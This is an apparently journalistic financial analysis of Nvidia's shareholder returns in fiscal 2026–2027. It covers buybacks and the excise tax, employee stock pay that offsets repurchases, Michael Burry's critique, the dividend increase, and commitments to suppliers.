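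The July quarter's accounts are roughly consistent with a 1% tax on purchases minus new shares. Nvidia's purchases cost $19.51 billion at the average prices it reported, which exclude the tax, and it deducted $19.67 billion from shareholders' equity for them. The difference is about $160 million, close to the $154 million that the 1% rate implies.

Companies record the tax as part of the cost of the shares, so it doesn't reduce reported profit. The $2.1 billion is also too small to change the earnings calculation, at about three days of profit at the October quarter's rate. The tax makes buybacks slightly less attractive relative to dividends, which it doesn't cover.

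### Do companies buy at the wrong time?

A common objection to buybacks is that companies buy the most when their shares are expensive. They have the most cash in a boom, when share prices tend to be high, and they save their cash in a slump. Companies in the S&P 500 spent about $172 billion on their own shares in the third quarter of 2007, just before the market peaked, according to Standard & Poor's. In the second quarter of 2009, soon after the market hit bottom, they spent about $24 billion.

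Nvidia could face the same problem. The AI boom produces its cash and supports its share price, and because Nvidia has pledged to return half of its free cash flow, the payout also depends on the boom. If demand for AI chips fell, Nvidia would probably have less money for repurchases just as its shares became cheaper.

Nvidia's history fits the objection too. Equibles, a financial data site, lists no spending on repurchases in fiscal 2020, 2021 or 2022, compared with $40.1 billion in fiscal 2026. $100 invested in Nvidia at the end of January 2021 had grown to $1,449 by January 2026, so the same money would have bought about 14 times as many shares at the earlier date. Nvidia had other plans for its cash in those years, though. It bought the networking company Mellanox for about $7 billion in 2020 and spent much of the next two years trying to acquire the chip designer Arm.

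More recently, though, waiting for a better price would have been a mistake. In fiscal 2026 Nvidia bought 282 million shares for $40.4 billion, an average of $143 each, and by September 2026 the price was about 60% higher. The purchases worked out well, but they don't show that Nvidia can tell when its shares are cheap, because almost any purchase would look good after a rise like that.

Researchers have found some evidence of good timing at other companies. Ikenberry, Lakonishok and Vermaelen (1995), in *Market underreaction to open market share repurchases*, studied US programs announced between 1980 and 1990. Over the next four years, the companies' shares outperformed those of similar companies by an average of 12%. Companies with low share prices relative to their book value (assets minus liabilities) outperformed by 45%, while those with high prices did not outperform.

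By this measure Nvidia belongs in the second group. It was worth about $5.6 trillion in September, or 24 times its book value of $229 billion in July. Book value is a crude measure for Nvidia, though, because it leaves out most of the value of the company's chip designs and software.

In *Do Firms Buy Their Stock at Bargain Prices?*, Ben-Rephael, Oded and Wohl (2014) studied companies' actual repurchases. They found that the smaller companies in the S&P 500 paid significantly less than the average market price, but the largest did not. They concluded that large companies use buybacks mainly to distribute spare cash. That seems true of Nvidia, which suggests that shareholders should expect the program to pay roughly average prices.

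The best reply to the objection is that a high share price doesn't always mean an expensive share. Nvidia's profits have grown so quickly that in September its shares were trading near their lowest multiple of earnings in more than a decade, according to the Reuters story published by KSL. By that standard, Nvidia was buying at a relatively good time. But a low multiple can also mean that investors expect profits to fall, and if they are right, the shares were not as cheap as they seemed.

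Regular buying avoids some of the problem, because a fixed amount of money buys more shares when the price is low. In the July quarter, Nvidia made 62% of its purchases in the five weeks with the lowest average price. It paid about $200 million less than it would have by buying the same number of shares each week, a saving of only 1% of what it spent, or a little more than the excise tax.

The target date could make this kind of timing harder, because a company that has to spend $45 billion a quarter can't hold back for long when it thinks its shares are expensive. If Nvidia slowed down and missed the date, investors might conclude that it is short of cash or less confident about its business.

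## How much of the buyback offsets shares given to employees

In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia repurchased 203 million shares, but the number outstanding fell by only 157 million because 46 million new shares went to employees. About 23% of the buyback therefore offset shares given to employees, compared with 39% in fiscal 2026. If the taxes Nvidia pays when employees receive their shares are included in the cost, these figures rise to 31% and 49%.

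Stock-based compensation is employee pay in the form of company shares. It saves cash on wages, but each new share reduces the portion of the company that existing shares represent, which investors call dilution. Nvidia recorded $6.4 billion of this pay in fiscal 2026, up 35% from the year before, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $150,000 per employee. Roughly three-quarters of the expense is for research and development staff.

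### From a promise to a share

Most of these awards are restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to give an employee one share at a later date, called vesting, if the employee still works there. The awards that vested in the first half of fiscal 2027 had an average value of $54.60 a share when Nvidia granted them, and the price had reached about $197 by the time they vested. For an employee with 100 such units, the process would have gone like this:

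1. Nvidia grants the 100 units. It issues no shares and pays no cash. Accounting rules fix the total expense at the value on that day, $5,460.
2. Nvidia records the $5,460 gradually while the employee works, usually over about four years. Changes in the share price don't affect the total.
3. The units vest. The 100 shares are now worth $19,700, and the employee owes income tax on that amount.
4. Nvidia withholds 37 of the shares and pays their value, about $7,300, to the tax authorities in cash. The employee receives the other 63, which are new shares.
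5. The employee keeps the 63 shares or sells them. A sale passes them to another investor and doesn't change the share count.

(The 37 shares reflect the average for the half-year, when Nvidia withheld 23 million of the 63 million shares that vested.)

Nvidia would have to buy 63 shares for about $12,400 to restore the original share count. Including the tax, the award would then have cost $19,700 in cash, 3.6 times the recorded expense.

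The gap arises because the number of units is fixed at the start. At most companies, that number depends on the share price around the time the employee joins, according to Sherwood News. If the price then rises, the company owes the same number of shares but pays more to replace each one. If the price instead falls to $30, replacing all 100 shares would cost $3,000, but the recorded expense would still be $5,460.

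The gap is similar across the company. The awards that vested in fiscal 2026 were worth $22.2 billion on their vesting dates, according to edgar.tools' *Stock-Based Compensation* (2026), a copy of a note from Nvidia's annual report. That is about 3.5 times the year's expense. Two years earlier, the vesting value was $8.2 billion.

Nvidia recovers some of the difference through lower taxes. A US company can generally deduct the value of shares when they vest from its taxable income, so a higher share price also lowers its tax bill. At the 21% federal rate, the deduction in the example would save up to $4,100, compared with about $1,100 if the price had not changed. Nvidia lists stock-based compensation among the reasons its tax rate is below 21%.

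Employees can also buy shares at a discount through a purchase plan, which bases the price on an earlier share price if that was lower. In the April quarter they paid $515 million for roughly 6 million shares, or about $86 each, while Nvidia was paying about $185 a share on the market.

### What happened to the share count

The formula for the share count is simple:

**Net change = shares issued − shares withheld for tax − shares repurchased**

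"Shares issued" covers shares from vesting awards and the employee purchase plan, plus a small number for key employees of companies Nvidia acquires (about 1 million in the first half of fiscal 2027).

| Millions of shares | Fiscal 2026 | First half of fiscal 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding at the start | 24,477 | 24,304 |
| Issued | +160 | +69 |
| Withheld for tax | −51 | −23 |
| Repurchased | −282 | −203 |
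| **Outstanding at the end** | **24,304** | **24,147** |
| Net change | −173 | −157 |

The fiscal 2026 figures for repurchases and withholding come from Nvidia's *Market for Registrant's Common Equity, Related Stockholder Matters and Issuer Purchases* (2026), and the 160 million shares issued is the number that reconciles the opening and closing balances. The table stops in July because Nvidia delayed its quarterly report for October.

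After tax withholding, employees received 109 million new shares in fiscal 2026 and 46 million in the next six months. Without repurchases, the 109 million would have increased the share count by about 0.4%. That is modest dilution for a year, but buying back that many shares is expensive at Nvidia's share price.

Multiplying the new shares by the average price Nvidia paid for its repurchases gives the cost of the offset:

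| | Fiscal 2026 | First half of fiscal 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repurchases | $40.4 billion | $39.8 billion |
| Average price per share | $143 | $196 |
| Spent on keeping the count level | $15.6 billion (39%) | $9.0 billion (23%) |
| Spent on reducing the count | $24.8 billion (61%) | $30.8 billion (77%) |

(The $39.8 billion includes the excise tax and purchases that Nvidia had not yet paid for.)

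The percentage depends heavily on how much Nvidia buys. In the second half of fiscal 2026, employees received 46 million new shares and Nvidia repurchased 89 million, so 52% of the repurchased shares offset those given to employees. In the next half-year, employees again received 46 million new shares, and the percentage fell to 23% only because Nvidia repurchased more.

### Do the withholding taxes count?

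Withholding has the same effect on the share count as a buyback, since Nvidia spends cash and fewer shares exist afterwards. In the example, Nvidia could instead issue all 100 shares to the employee, who would sell 37 on the market to pay the tax. To keep the share count level, Nvidia would then need to buy back 100 shares instead of 63. It would spend the same $19,700, but all of it would appear as share repurchases.

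It therefore makes sense to include the taxes in the cost of preventing dilution. They then also belong in the total spent on Nvidia's shares, or the percentage will be too high.

| $ billion | Fiscal 2026 | First half of fiscal 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repurchases that kept the count level | 15.6 | 9.0 |
| Withholding taxes | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| **Cost of preventing dilution** | **23.5** | **13.5** |
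| All repurchases plus withholding taxes | 48.3 | 44.3 |
| Portion that prevented dilution | 49% | 31% |
| Recorded expense for stock pay | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The $23.5 billion for fiscal 2026 is close to the $22.2 billion that the awards were worth at vesting, because both are market values of roughly the same shares. The purchase plan and the timing of the repurchases probably explain most of the difference.

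### The offset in the rest of the program

At the first half's pace, employees will receive about 117 million more shares between 25 October 2026 and the end of fiscal 2028. Buying back that many shares at September's price would cost $27 billion, or 12% of the $227.3 billion still authorized. If Nvidia only keeps buying at the October quarter's rate, it will spend $112 billion, and offsetting the employee shares will take 24% of that.

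A higher share price would increase these percentages, because the same money would buy fewer shares. At $300 a share, the $227.3 billion would buy about 758 million shares, and 15% of them would offset shares given to employees.

The number of new shares will probably fall, though. Nvidia mostly sets awards in dollars, or at least prices them when it grants them, so a higher share price means fewer shares for each dollar of pay. A $100,000 award came to about 1,830 shares at $54.60 each, but only about 540 at $183.74, the average for awards granted in the first half of fiscal 2027. Shares are also vesting faster than Nvidia is promising new ones. In that half, it granted 49 million, while 63 million vested and departing employees and others forfeited 7 million. The total still waiting to vest fell from 189 million to 168 million, even though the half included the April quarter, when Nvidia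 granted 44 million of the 49 million.

The share count used to calculate diluted earnings per share, which includes some shares not yet issued, shows a similar pattern. Employee awards added 105 million shares to that count in the April quarter, down from 170 million a year earlier, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

The gap between the cost of offsetting employee shares and the expense Nvidia records for them should also narrow. The units still unvested in July had an average grant value of $120.41. At a share price of $231, offsetting them would cost 1.9 times the recorded expense, compared with 3.6 times for the units that vested in the first half. Another large rise in the share price would widen the gap again.

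### Burry's calculation and Nvidia's reply

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that shares given to employees had offset years of Nvidia's buybacks. He calculated that the company had spent about $113 billion on repurchases over seven years while its share count rose by 47 million, according to PC-Tablet's *Nvidia Rejects Michael Burry's Claims That AI Chip Giant Hurts Shareholder Value*. He estimated that this had reduced "owner's earnings," roughly the cash a company's owners could take out of it, by about 50%. If the entire buyback is counted as a cost of paying employees, that implies owner's earnings of about $225 billion before the reduction.

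Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts. Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) dates the exchange to the days before 24 November. Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* (2025) describes the memo as a point-by-point rebuttal that also addressed claims about inventories and late-paying customers.

The memo said that Nvidia had repurchased $91 billion of shares since 2018, not $112.5 billion, and that Burry "appears to have incorrectly included RSU taxes." It added that employee grants "should not be conflated with the performance of the repurchase program," The American Bazaar reported. Burry said he stood by his analysis, according to a news report copied on the chip industry forum SemiWiki.

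Nvidia's total of $91 billion is correct. Equibles lists repurchases of $1.6 billion in fiscal 2019, none in the next three years, and then $10.0 billion in fiscal 2023, $9.5 billion in 2024 and $33.7 billion in 2025. Nvidia spent about $36 billion more in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, which brings the sum to Nvidia's total. Burry's figure is $21.5 billion higher because he mistakenly counted money for employees' taxes as repurchases.

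But the correction doesn't address Burry's main point. If the share count rose by 47 million despite $91 billion of repurchases, shares issued to employees offset all of the repurchases over that period. Burry also had a good reason to include the taxes, because the count would have risen even more if Nvidia hadn't withheld shares to cover them.

His bigger mistake was to count everything Nvidia spent on buybacks as employee pay. Nvidia kept issuing shares in fiscal 2020 to 2022 but bought none back. When it resumed buying, the price was much higher, so replacing those earlier shares cost far more than they had been worth when employees received them. The extra cost came from when Nvidia chose to buy, and employees who kept their shares gained from the rise as any other shareholder did.

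The value of awards at vesting avoids this problem. It totaled $45.5 billion for fiscal 2024 to 2026. If each of the five previous years had matched fiscal 2024's $8.2 billion, the eight-year total would be $86.5 billion, including shares withheld for tax. That is $26 billion less than Burry's figure, and it is probably too high because Nvidia was much smaller in those earlier years. But the value at vesting in recent years was several times the expense Nvidia recorded, so Burry was right that the reported figures understated the cost at market prices.

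His complaint about the share count is now out of date. The count fell by 157 million in the first half of fiscal 2027, more than three times the increase he cited, leaving it below its 2018 level.

### Stock pay in adjusted profit

At the time of the dispute, Nvidia excluded the expense of stock-based compensation from its non-GAAP results, the adjusted profit figures it publishes alongside those required by GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. GAAP profit already reflected the expense, but many analysts focus more on the adjusted figures.

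In February 2026 Kress announced that the adjusted figures would include stock pay starting in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Gerut (2026) wrote in Fortune that the change surprised even some close observers of the company. Nvidia first applied it in its results of 20 May and also recalculated earlier periods. Adjusted earnings for the April quarter of 2025, for example, fell from the originally reported 81 cents a share to 78 cents.

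Counting stock pay as an expense lowers Nvidia's adjusted profit only slightly. The April 2026 quarter included $1.9 billion of stock pay, or about $1.6 billion after tax, and leaving it out would have raised adjusted profit by around 3.5%. Jay Ritter, a professor emeritus at the University of Florida, told Fortune that the cost barely affects a company that earns roughly $3 million per employee. Other chip companies can't absorb the cost as easily, according to Fortune, so Nvidia's switch to counting it also makes Nvidia look better next to competitors that still exclude it.

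Under the old method, Nvidia's adjusted earnings per share excluded employees' stock pay but still benefited from the buybacks that offset the shares they received. This was the strongest support for Burry's criticism, and Nvidia changed the method three months after the dispute. It is unclear whether he influenced the decision. Investors such as Warren Buffett had complained about excluding stock pay for much longer.

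The new method still values employee shares as of the date they were granted. Under this method, Nvidia deducted $4.0 billion before tax in the first half of fiscal 2027, while it spent $13.5 billion to prevent dilution. Free cash flow, the measure in Nvidia's pledge to shareholders, is calculated without deducting either amount.

### Is the offset really pay?

One view is that a buyback that only replaces employee shares is part of the cost of paying employees. The company gives them shares instead of cash, then spends cash to buy back the same number of shares. Shareholders who stay own the same percentage as before, and the company has less money.

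In its memo, Nvidia took the other view, that granting shares and repurchasing them are separate decisions. A grant is a good deal if the employee's work is worth more than the shares, and a repurchase is if the shares are worth more than their price. If Nvidia kept paying its staff in shares and never bought any back, its shareholders would still bear the cost through dilution.

If a company worth $100 with 100 shares gives 10 new shares to its staff, the value of each share falls from $1 to about 91 cents. Buying back 10 shares at that price costs $9.09. The company then has 100 shares again, but each is still worth about 91 cents because the company is now worth $90.91.

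The original shareholders lost 9 cents a share when the company issued the new shares, and the buyback neither added to that loss nor reversed it. Nvidia is right to that extent. But if the employees sell their shares in the buyback, they receive the $9.09 and the original shareholders get nothing, just as if the company had paid cash wages. It would be misleading to call that $9.09 a return of capital to the original shareholders.

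When the share price rises before vesting, it is harder to say how much of the cost is pay. In the earlier example, Nvidia could have bought the 100 shares for $5,460 on the day it granted the units and kept them for the employee. By waiting, it kept the use of the cash but took the risk that the shares would become more expensive. On this reasoning, existing shareholders bear both the recorded expense, which is a fair measure of what Nvidia agreed to pay, and the other $14,240, which is the cost of taking that risk.

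The first view is more useful for measuring how much cash reaches continuing shareholders. Nvidia returned $45.3 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, or 65% of its free cash flow. Excluding the $9.0 billion of repurchases that offset employee shares, the share would be 52%, just above the promised half. If the full $13.5 billion is also deducted from free cash flow, as a cash wage would be, the share is 64%.

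## The dividend and the planned increases

Nvidia pays a quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share, or $1.00 a year, up from 1 cent a quarter before June 2026. It announced the increase on 20 May with its April-quarter results and first paid the new rate on 26 June to those who owned shares on 4 June, according to Nvidia's release. None of this money goes toward offsetting shares issued to employees, so all of it reaches existing shareholders.

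Nvidia's old dividend was very small. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, the company returned $37.0 billion to shareholders (Nvidia, 2025), and only about 2% of that was dividends. Axios reported that before the May increase, analysts saw the company's "relatively skimpy cash return policy" as something executives could change to make the shares more popular. The share price fluctuated in after-hours trading on the evening the increase was announced, but Nvidia had published its results at the same time, so it is hard to tell what investors thought of the dividend.

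### Cost and yield

With about 24.1 billion shares outstanding, the dividend costs Nvidia $24.1 billion a year, up from just under $1 billion. That is 9% of Nvidia's annualized profit for the October quarter. The buyback lowers the cost slightly because Nvidia pays no dividend on shares it has retired. If the full program retires a billion shares, Nvidia could raise the dividend per share by about 4% without spending more on dividends in total.

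The dividend yield is a year's dividends divided by the share price. Nvidia traded at $229.25 on the morning of the September announcement (Moadel, 2026, *NVIDIA Rises 2% as Board Authorizes Record $150B Buyback Increase*). At that price the yield is 0.44%, so $10,000 of Nvidia shares brings in about $44 a year. The old dividend would have brought in less than $2. Large US companies as a group yield roughly 1%.

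A fall in the share price raises the yield even if the dividend stays the same. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Approves $150 Billion Buyback Ahead of Huang's Congressional Hearings* (2026) gives a price of $149.30 for 27 November, which would put the yield at 0.67%. But the article presents September's buyback as new, so the price needs checking against a better source.

Dividends are now a noticeable part of what Nvidia returns, but still much the smaller part:

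| Period | Dividends, $ billion | Repurchases, $ billion | Dividends as a portion of cash returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April quarter | 0.2 | 19.3 | 1% |
| July quarter | 6.0 | 19.7 | 23% |
| October quarter (estimated split) | 6.0 | 22.1 | 21% |
| First nine months | 12.3 | 61.1 | 17% |

The dividend's share of the cash Nvidia returns to shareholders will drop to about 12% if the company raises repurchases to $45 billion a quarter, the pace it needs to use the whole authorization by January 2028, and leaves the dividend unchanged.

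### What Nvidia has said about further increases

Nvidia has signaled that the dividend will rise again but has not given an amount or a date.

Kress made the clearest statement on the May earnings call. She attributed the increase to "confidence in our long-term free cash flow outlook" and added, "We plan to review our dividend on a regular basis," according to CEOInterviews' *Colette Kress on dividend increase*. That is weaker than a plan to raise the dividend, since a review can end with no change. The transcript puts the new dividend at 20 cents, but Nvidia's release gives 25, so either Kress misspoke or the transcriber misheard.

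A stronger version appeared in September in ServerNews' *Дженсен Хуанг уверен в завтрашнем дне* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site. It reports that Nvidia plans to increase the dividend from 25 cents but has not specified how much or when. The article paraphrases the company without naming a speaker, so it is hard to judge how firm the plan is. Huang's statement that day, as the Associated Press quoted it, mentioned returning capital to shareholders but not the dividend.

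Two months later, the dividend was still 25 cents. Xinhua reported that the payment due on 23 December is the third in a row at that rate. This is consistent with both statements, because many companies change their dividend only once a year. If Nvidia does the same, the next increase would come around May 2027. Nvidia's May release also listed future dividends among its "forward-looking statements," the legal label for expectations that a company does not guarantee.

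### Why companies avoid cutting dividends

A company can slow its buyback without announcing it. Shareholders find out from the next quarterly report, and the company can cite the share price or a better use for the money. If it cuts its dividend, however, it has to announce the smaller amount publicly. Investors tend to take a cut as a sign that management expects bad years ahead, and those who rely on the income may sell.

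The economist John Lintner (1956) described how managers deal with this in *Distribution of Incomes of Corporations Among Dividends, Retained Earnings, and Taxes*, which drew on interviews at 28 US companies. The managers didn't work out the ideal dividend from scratch each year. They started from the existing one and asked whether there was a good reason to change it. Most had a long-term target, set as a fraction of profit, but they moved only part of the way toward it each year in case the profit didn't last. In simplified form:

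**Change in dividend = c × (r × E − last year's dividend)**

E is this year's earnings per share, r is the target fraction and c is the share of the gap the company closes in a year. Lintner's equation also has a constant, which allows for managers being more willing to raise dividends than to cut them. For US companies as a whole between 1918 and 1941, Lintner estimated r at about 50% and c at about 30%.

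If Nvidia followed Lintner's averages, its profit at the October rate, $10.84 a share, would give a target dividend of $5.42 a year. Starting from the old 4 cents, the first increase would be 30% of the gap, or $1.61, for a dividend of $1.65. If profit then fell by half, the target would drop to $2.71, but the dividend would still rise to $1.97 because the slow adjustment had kept it below the target.

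Nvidia's dividend of $1.00 is much lower than even this cautious rule implies, so caution alone doesn't explain it. Because companies rarely bought back shares in Lintner's time, a company that wanted to return half of its profit had to do it almost entirely through dividends.

For *Payout policy in the 21st century* (2005), Brav, Graham, Harvey and colleagues surveyed 384 financial executives and interviewed 23 more about how they choose between dividends and repurchases. About 94% of those at dividend-paying companies said they tried to avoid reducing the dividend. Almost nine in ten said a reduction had negative consequences, but fewer than one in four said so about reducing repurchases. Executives tended to give maintaining the dividend the same priority as investment, and to buy back shares with the money left over. Many said they would pay a smaller dividend if they could start again.

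These answers are two decades old and record what executives said about themselves, but Nvidia has behaved the same way. It kept paying a dividend of roughly $400 million a year from fiscal 2020 to 2022, when it bought back no shares. Other companies also treat buybacks as easier to stop than dividends. Alphabet stopped its repurchases in 2026, as Hoffman noted, and buybacks overall fell by about 50% from July through 23 September, according to the Reuters story published by KSL.

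Nvidia's competitor Intel suspended its dividend in August 2024 to save cash, and its shares fell 26% the next day. The dividend was only part of the reason, because Intel had also reported poor results and announced about 15,000 job cuts. Companies usually cut dividends when other things are going wrong, so investors have learned to associate a cut with trouble.

A modest dividend and a large buyback therefore suit a company whose cash flow swings as much as Nvidia's. At the rate of the first half of fiscal 2027, free cash flow is about $140 billion a year. Nvidia has pledged to return at least half of that, or $70 billion, which would consist of $24 billion in dividends and $46 billion in repurchases. If free cash flow fell by half, the minimum would fall to $35 billion. Nvidia could then cut repurchases by about three-quarters, to $11 billion, without having to announce a cut to its $24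 billion dividend.

This flexibility has a drawback for shareholders. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it, and that debt restrains them better than a promised payout because lenders can enforce repayment. A dividend restrains managers less than debt but more than a buyback, since Nvidia could legally stop paying it but doing so would be embarrassing. Investors who doubt that Nvidia spends its spare cash well therefore have a reason to prefer a larger dividend, even if they expect to receive the same total either way.

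### Who benefits from each

Taxable investors usually do better with a buyback than with a dividend. Most Americans who owe tax on dividends pay a federal rate of 15%, and those with the highest incomes pay up to 23.8%. The same rates apply to gains on shares held for more than a year, but an investor owes that tax only after selling, and only on the profit.

An investor in the 15% bracket who owns 100 shares bought at $100 each would receive $100 a year in dividends and owe $15 in tax. If Nvidia spent the same money on repurchases instead, she would owe no tax unless she sold shares. To get $100 in cash, she could sell a little less than half a share at $229.25. About $56 of the proceeds would be profit, so the tax would be about $8.50. If she never sold, her heirs could usually avoid tax on the gain up to her death.

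The tax difference is often larger for foreign investors. The US generally withholds 30% of their dividends, or 15% under many tax treaties, but rarely taxes their gains on US shares. Even so, the executives whom Brav and colleagues surveyed rated taxes as secondary, well behind the fear of having to cut a dividend.

Tax-exempt funds, such as pension funds and university endowments, owe no tax on dividends or buybacks and mainly care whether Nvidia pays a fair price for its shares. Index funds also get cash from both. A fund that tracks the market owns about the same percentage of every company, so when Nvidia retires 4% of its shares, the fund eventually sells about 4% of its Nvidia holding.

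Income funds get more from a dividend. Some can own only companies that pay one, but Nvidia already qualified with its 1-cent dividend. The increase matters more to funds that weight their holdings by each company's total dividend payments, because Nvidia's $24 billion a year is among the largest in the US. Funds that look for high yields still have little reason to buy a share yielding 0.44%. Others want a record of annual increases, often ten years long, and Nvidia's split-adjusted dividend was flat from late 2018 to 2024. Small, regular increases would do more to attract those funds than another big jump.

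**Employees with unvested shares** generally don't receive dividends, so Nvidia values new awards at a small discount to the share price. A dividend takes cash out of the company before these employees own their shares, while a buyback at a fair price leaves the value of each unvested share unchanged. With 168 million units unvested in July, the missed dividends come to about $168 million a year.

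This could give managers, who hold many such awards, a personal reason to prefer buybacks. Fenn and Liang (2001), in *Corporate payout policy and managerial stock incentives*, found that companies whose managers held more stock options tended to pay lower dividends. At Nvidia the incentive is weak for now, because an employee with $22,925 of unvested shares misses only $100 a year in dividends.

### An illustration for fiscal 2028

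Nvidia has given no target for the dividend, so the following scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes the company spends its remaining repurchase authorization at an even pace, which means $179 billion of repurchases in fiscal 2028. The current dividend adds $24 billion, bringing the total returned to shareholders to about $203 billion. The table keeps that total and the share count of 24.1 billion fixed, and changes only how the money is divided between dividends and repurchases.

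| Dividends as a portion of cash returned | Total dividends, $ billion | Repurchases, $ billion | Dividend per share each quarter | Annual dividend per share | Yield at $229.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% (current dividend) | 24.1 | 179.1 | 25 cents | $1.00 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 50.8 | 152.4 | 53 cents | $2.11 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 101.6 | 101.6 | $1.05 | $4.22 | 1.8% |

The amounts would be lower if Nvidia returned only the minimum it has pledged, which is half of its free cash flow. With revenue of $741 billion, and 39% of it becoming free cash flow as in the first half of fiscal 2027, that minimum would be about $145 billion. Using 25% of it for dividends would pay 37 cents a share each quarter, and using 50% would pay 75 cents.

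Nvidia could afford any of these dividends in a year as good as the one it expects, but keeping them up in a bad year would be harder. Its free cash flow in fiscal 2026 was about $97 billion. If free cash flow fell back to that level, the current dividend would use a quarter of it and a 53-cent dividend about half. A $1.05 dividend would cost more than all of it, and Nvidia would have to borrow, draw on savings or cut the dividend, which companies try hard to avoid.

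## Money committed to suppliers

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers more than tripled from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion on 25 October. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) and *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Schilling) both give the October total.

### Why Nvidia orders so far ahead

Nvidia's data center processors depend on four scarce inputs, and other companies make all of them:

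- **Chips.** Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, in a process with hundreds of steps.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** This is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK hynix, Samsung Electronics and Micron make nearly all of it.
- **Advanced packaging.** A packaging company mounts the processor and memory close together, usually on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring.
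- **Substrates.** A substrate is the small board under the package that connects it to the rest of the computer.

The production times in the table are rough industry figures. The capacity figures for packaging and substrates come from expansions Nvidia announced in October and November 2026.

| Input | Time to make a batch | Time to add capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 3 to 4 months | 2 to 3 years or more for a new factory |
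| High-bandwidth memory | about 6 months | 2 years or more for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | 1 to 2 months | up to about 2.5 years |
| Substrates | 1 to 3 months | about 15 to 22 months |

Some of these steps must happen in sequence, and Nvidia has warned in its annual reports that lead times for some products have exceeded a year. That is already a long way ahead to forecast demand, but the time needed to add capacity matters more when sales are growing by 75% a year. If Nvidia wants far more substrates in 2028, suppliers have to start building the production lines in 2026.

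A memory maker that builds a factory for one customer could be left with an idle plant if that customer's orders fall sharply, and memory companies have been through several such slumps. Suppliers are reluctant to take that risk alone, so they ask for long contracts or money up front.

Nvidia also needs the inputs in matching quantities. If it has enough processors and memory but too few substrates, for example, it can't finish the product, and the processors and memory sit in inventory.

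### From $119 billion to $390 billion

Supply commitments were already growing fast in fiscal 2026. They rose 63% in the quarter to October 2025 alone, according to Alpha Spread, a financial data site. The increases in fiscal 2027 were much larger:

| Date | Supply commitments, $ billion | Increase over the quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 April 2026 | 119 | |
| 26 July 2026 | 279 | 134% |
| 25 October 2026 | 390 | 40% |

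In its August commentary, Nvidia attributed the July quarter's increase in supply commitments, from $119 billion to $279 billion, primarily to memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts the memory purchases at up to $160 billion, including a supply pact with SK hynix. But $160 billion is the whole increase in supply commitments, so the figure appears to include more than memory.

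The increase also understates Nvidia's new commitments, because the company was paying for older orders while it placed new ones. The products it sold in the July quarter cost it $24.1 billion, and it added $5.8 billion to inventory. If suppliers provided most of that, Nvidia made roughly $190 billion of new commitments in three months.

The August commentary gives the years in which the $279 billion falls due:

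| Fiscal year | Supply commitments due, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Rest of 2027 | 92 |
| 2028 | 87 |
| 2029 | 88 |
| 2030 | 6 |
| 2031 | 5 |
| 2032 and later | 1 |

About 96% of the money is due by January 2029. Ordinary orders for parts would mostly be due within about a year, so the $88 billion due in fiscal 2029 suggests that the memory agreements run for about three years.

The $92 billion for the second half of fiscal 2027 is more than Nvidia needs for the products it expects to sell. At its reported margin for the October quarter and its forecast for the January quarter, those products will cost about $66 billion. The other $26 billion would go into inventory or prepayments, or remain unpaid for a while after delivery. This is one reason to expect free cash flow to stay below profit.

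Most of the $390 billion, though, is the future cost of products that Nvidia plans to sell. The earlier estimates of free cash flow already allow for product costs, so subtracting the whole amount from the cash available to shareholders would count most of it twice. At a gross margin of 71.5%, the middle of Nvidia's latest forecast, $390 billion of product costs would support almost $1.4 trillion of sales, nearly twice the revenue the company expects in fiscal 2028. The commitments would drain cash only if those sales didn't happen or happened late.

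### When the cash leaves

Nvidia can support a supplier in several ways, which differ in when Nvidia pays and how easily it can back out. The terms below are typical, but individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | When cash leaves | Where it appears | Can Nvidia cancel? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase order | Usually some weeks after delivery | In the list of commitments, then in inventory | Often, but it may owe the supplier's costs so far; some orders are firm |
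| Long-term agreement | As the supplier delivers, often with a yearly minimum | In the list of commitments, then in inventory | Rarely below the minimum |
| Prepayment | Before delivery, sometimes by years | As a prepaid asset, then in inventory | The cash has gone; getting it back depends on the contract |
| Capacity payment | Before or during the reserved period | As a prepaid or other asset, then in product costs | Usually not, even if the capacity is idle |
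| Equity in a supplier | When Nvidia buys the shares | Among its investments | No, but it can sell the shares at the market price |

Suppose Nvidia prepays $100 toward $400 of substrates, and the supplier takes $25 off each of four $100 invoices. Nvidia then pays $75 for each delivery. The prepayment reduces free cash flow by $100 on the day Nvidia makes it, but the prepaid asset falls from $100 to zero only as the substrates arrive.

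Buying a stake in a supplier, unlike prepaying one, does not reduce free cash flow. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of shares in Intel, which was to design custom processors for it. A prepayment of the same size would have lowered free cash flow by $5 billion and, under Nvidia's current pledge, lowered the minimum it must return to shareholders by $2.5 billion.

According to Nvidia's annual reports, some agreements let the company cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order, though it may have to pay costs the supplier has already incurred. Nvidia has also placed non-cancelable orders well ahead of normal lead times, and has paid premiums and deposits to secure capacity. Some of the $390 billion is therefore easier to cancel than the rest, but Nvidia doesn't publish how much of it is cancelable.

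### The supplier expansion plans

On 21 October 2026 Nvidia announced plans with six suppliers to add capacity for substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. Huang said at the time that demand was enormous and capacity was the bottleneck, according to *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site DoNews. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) described the plans as reserving capacity at nearly every stage of the supply chain.

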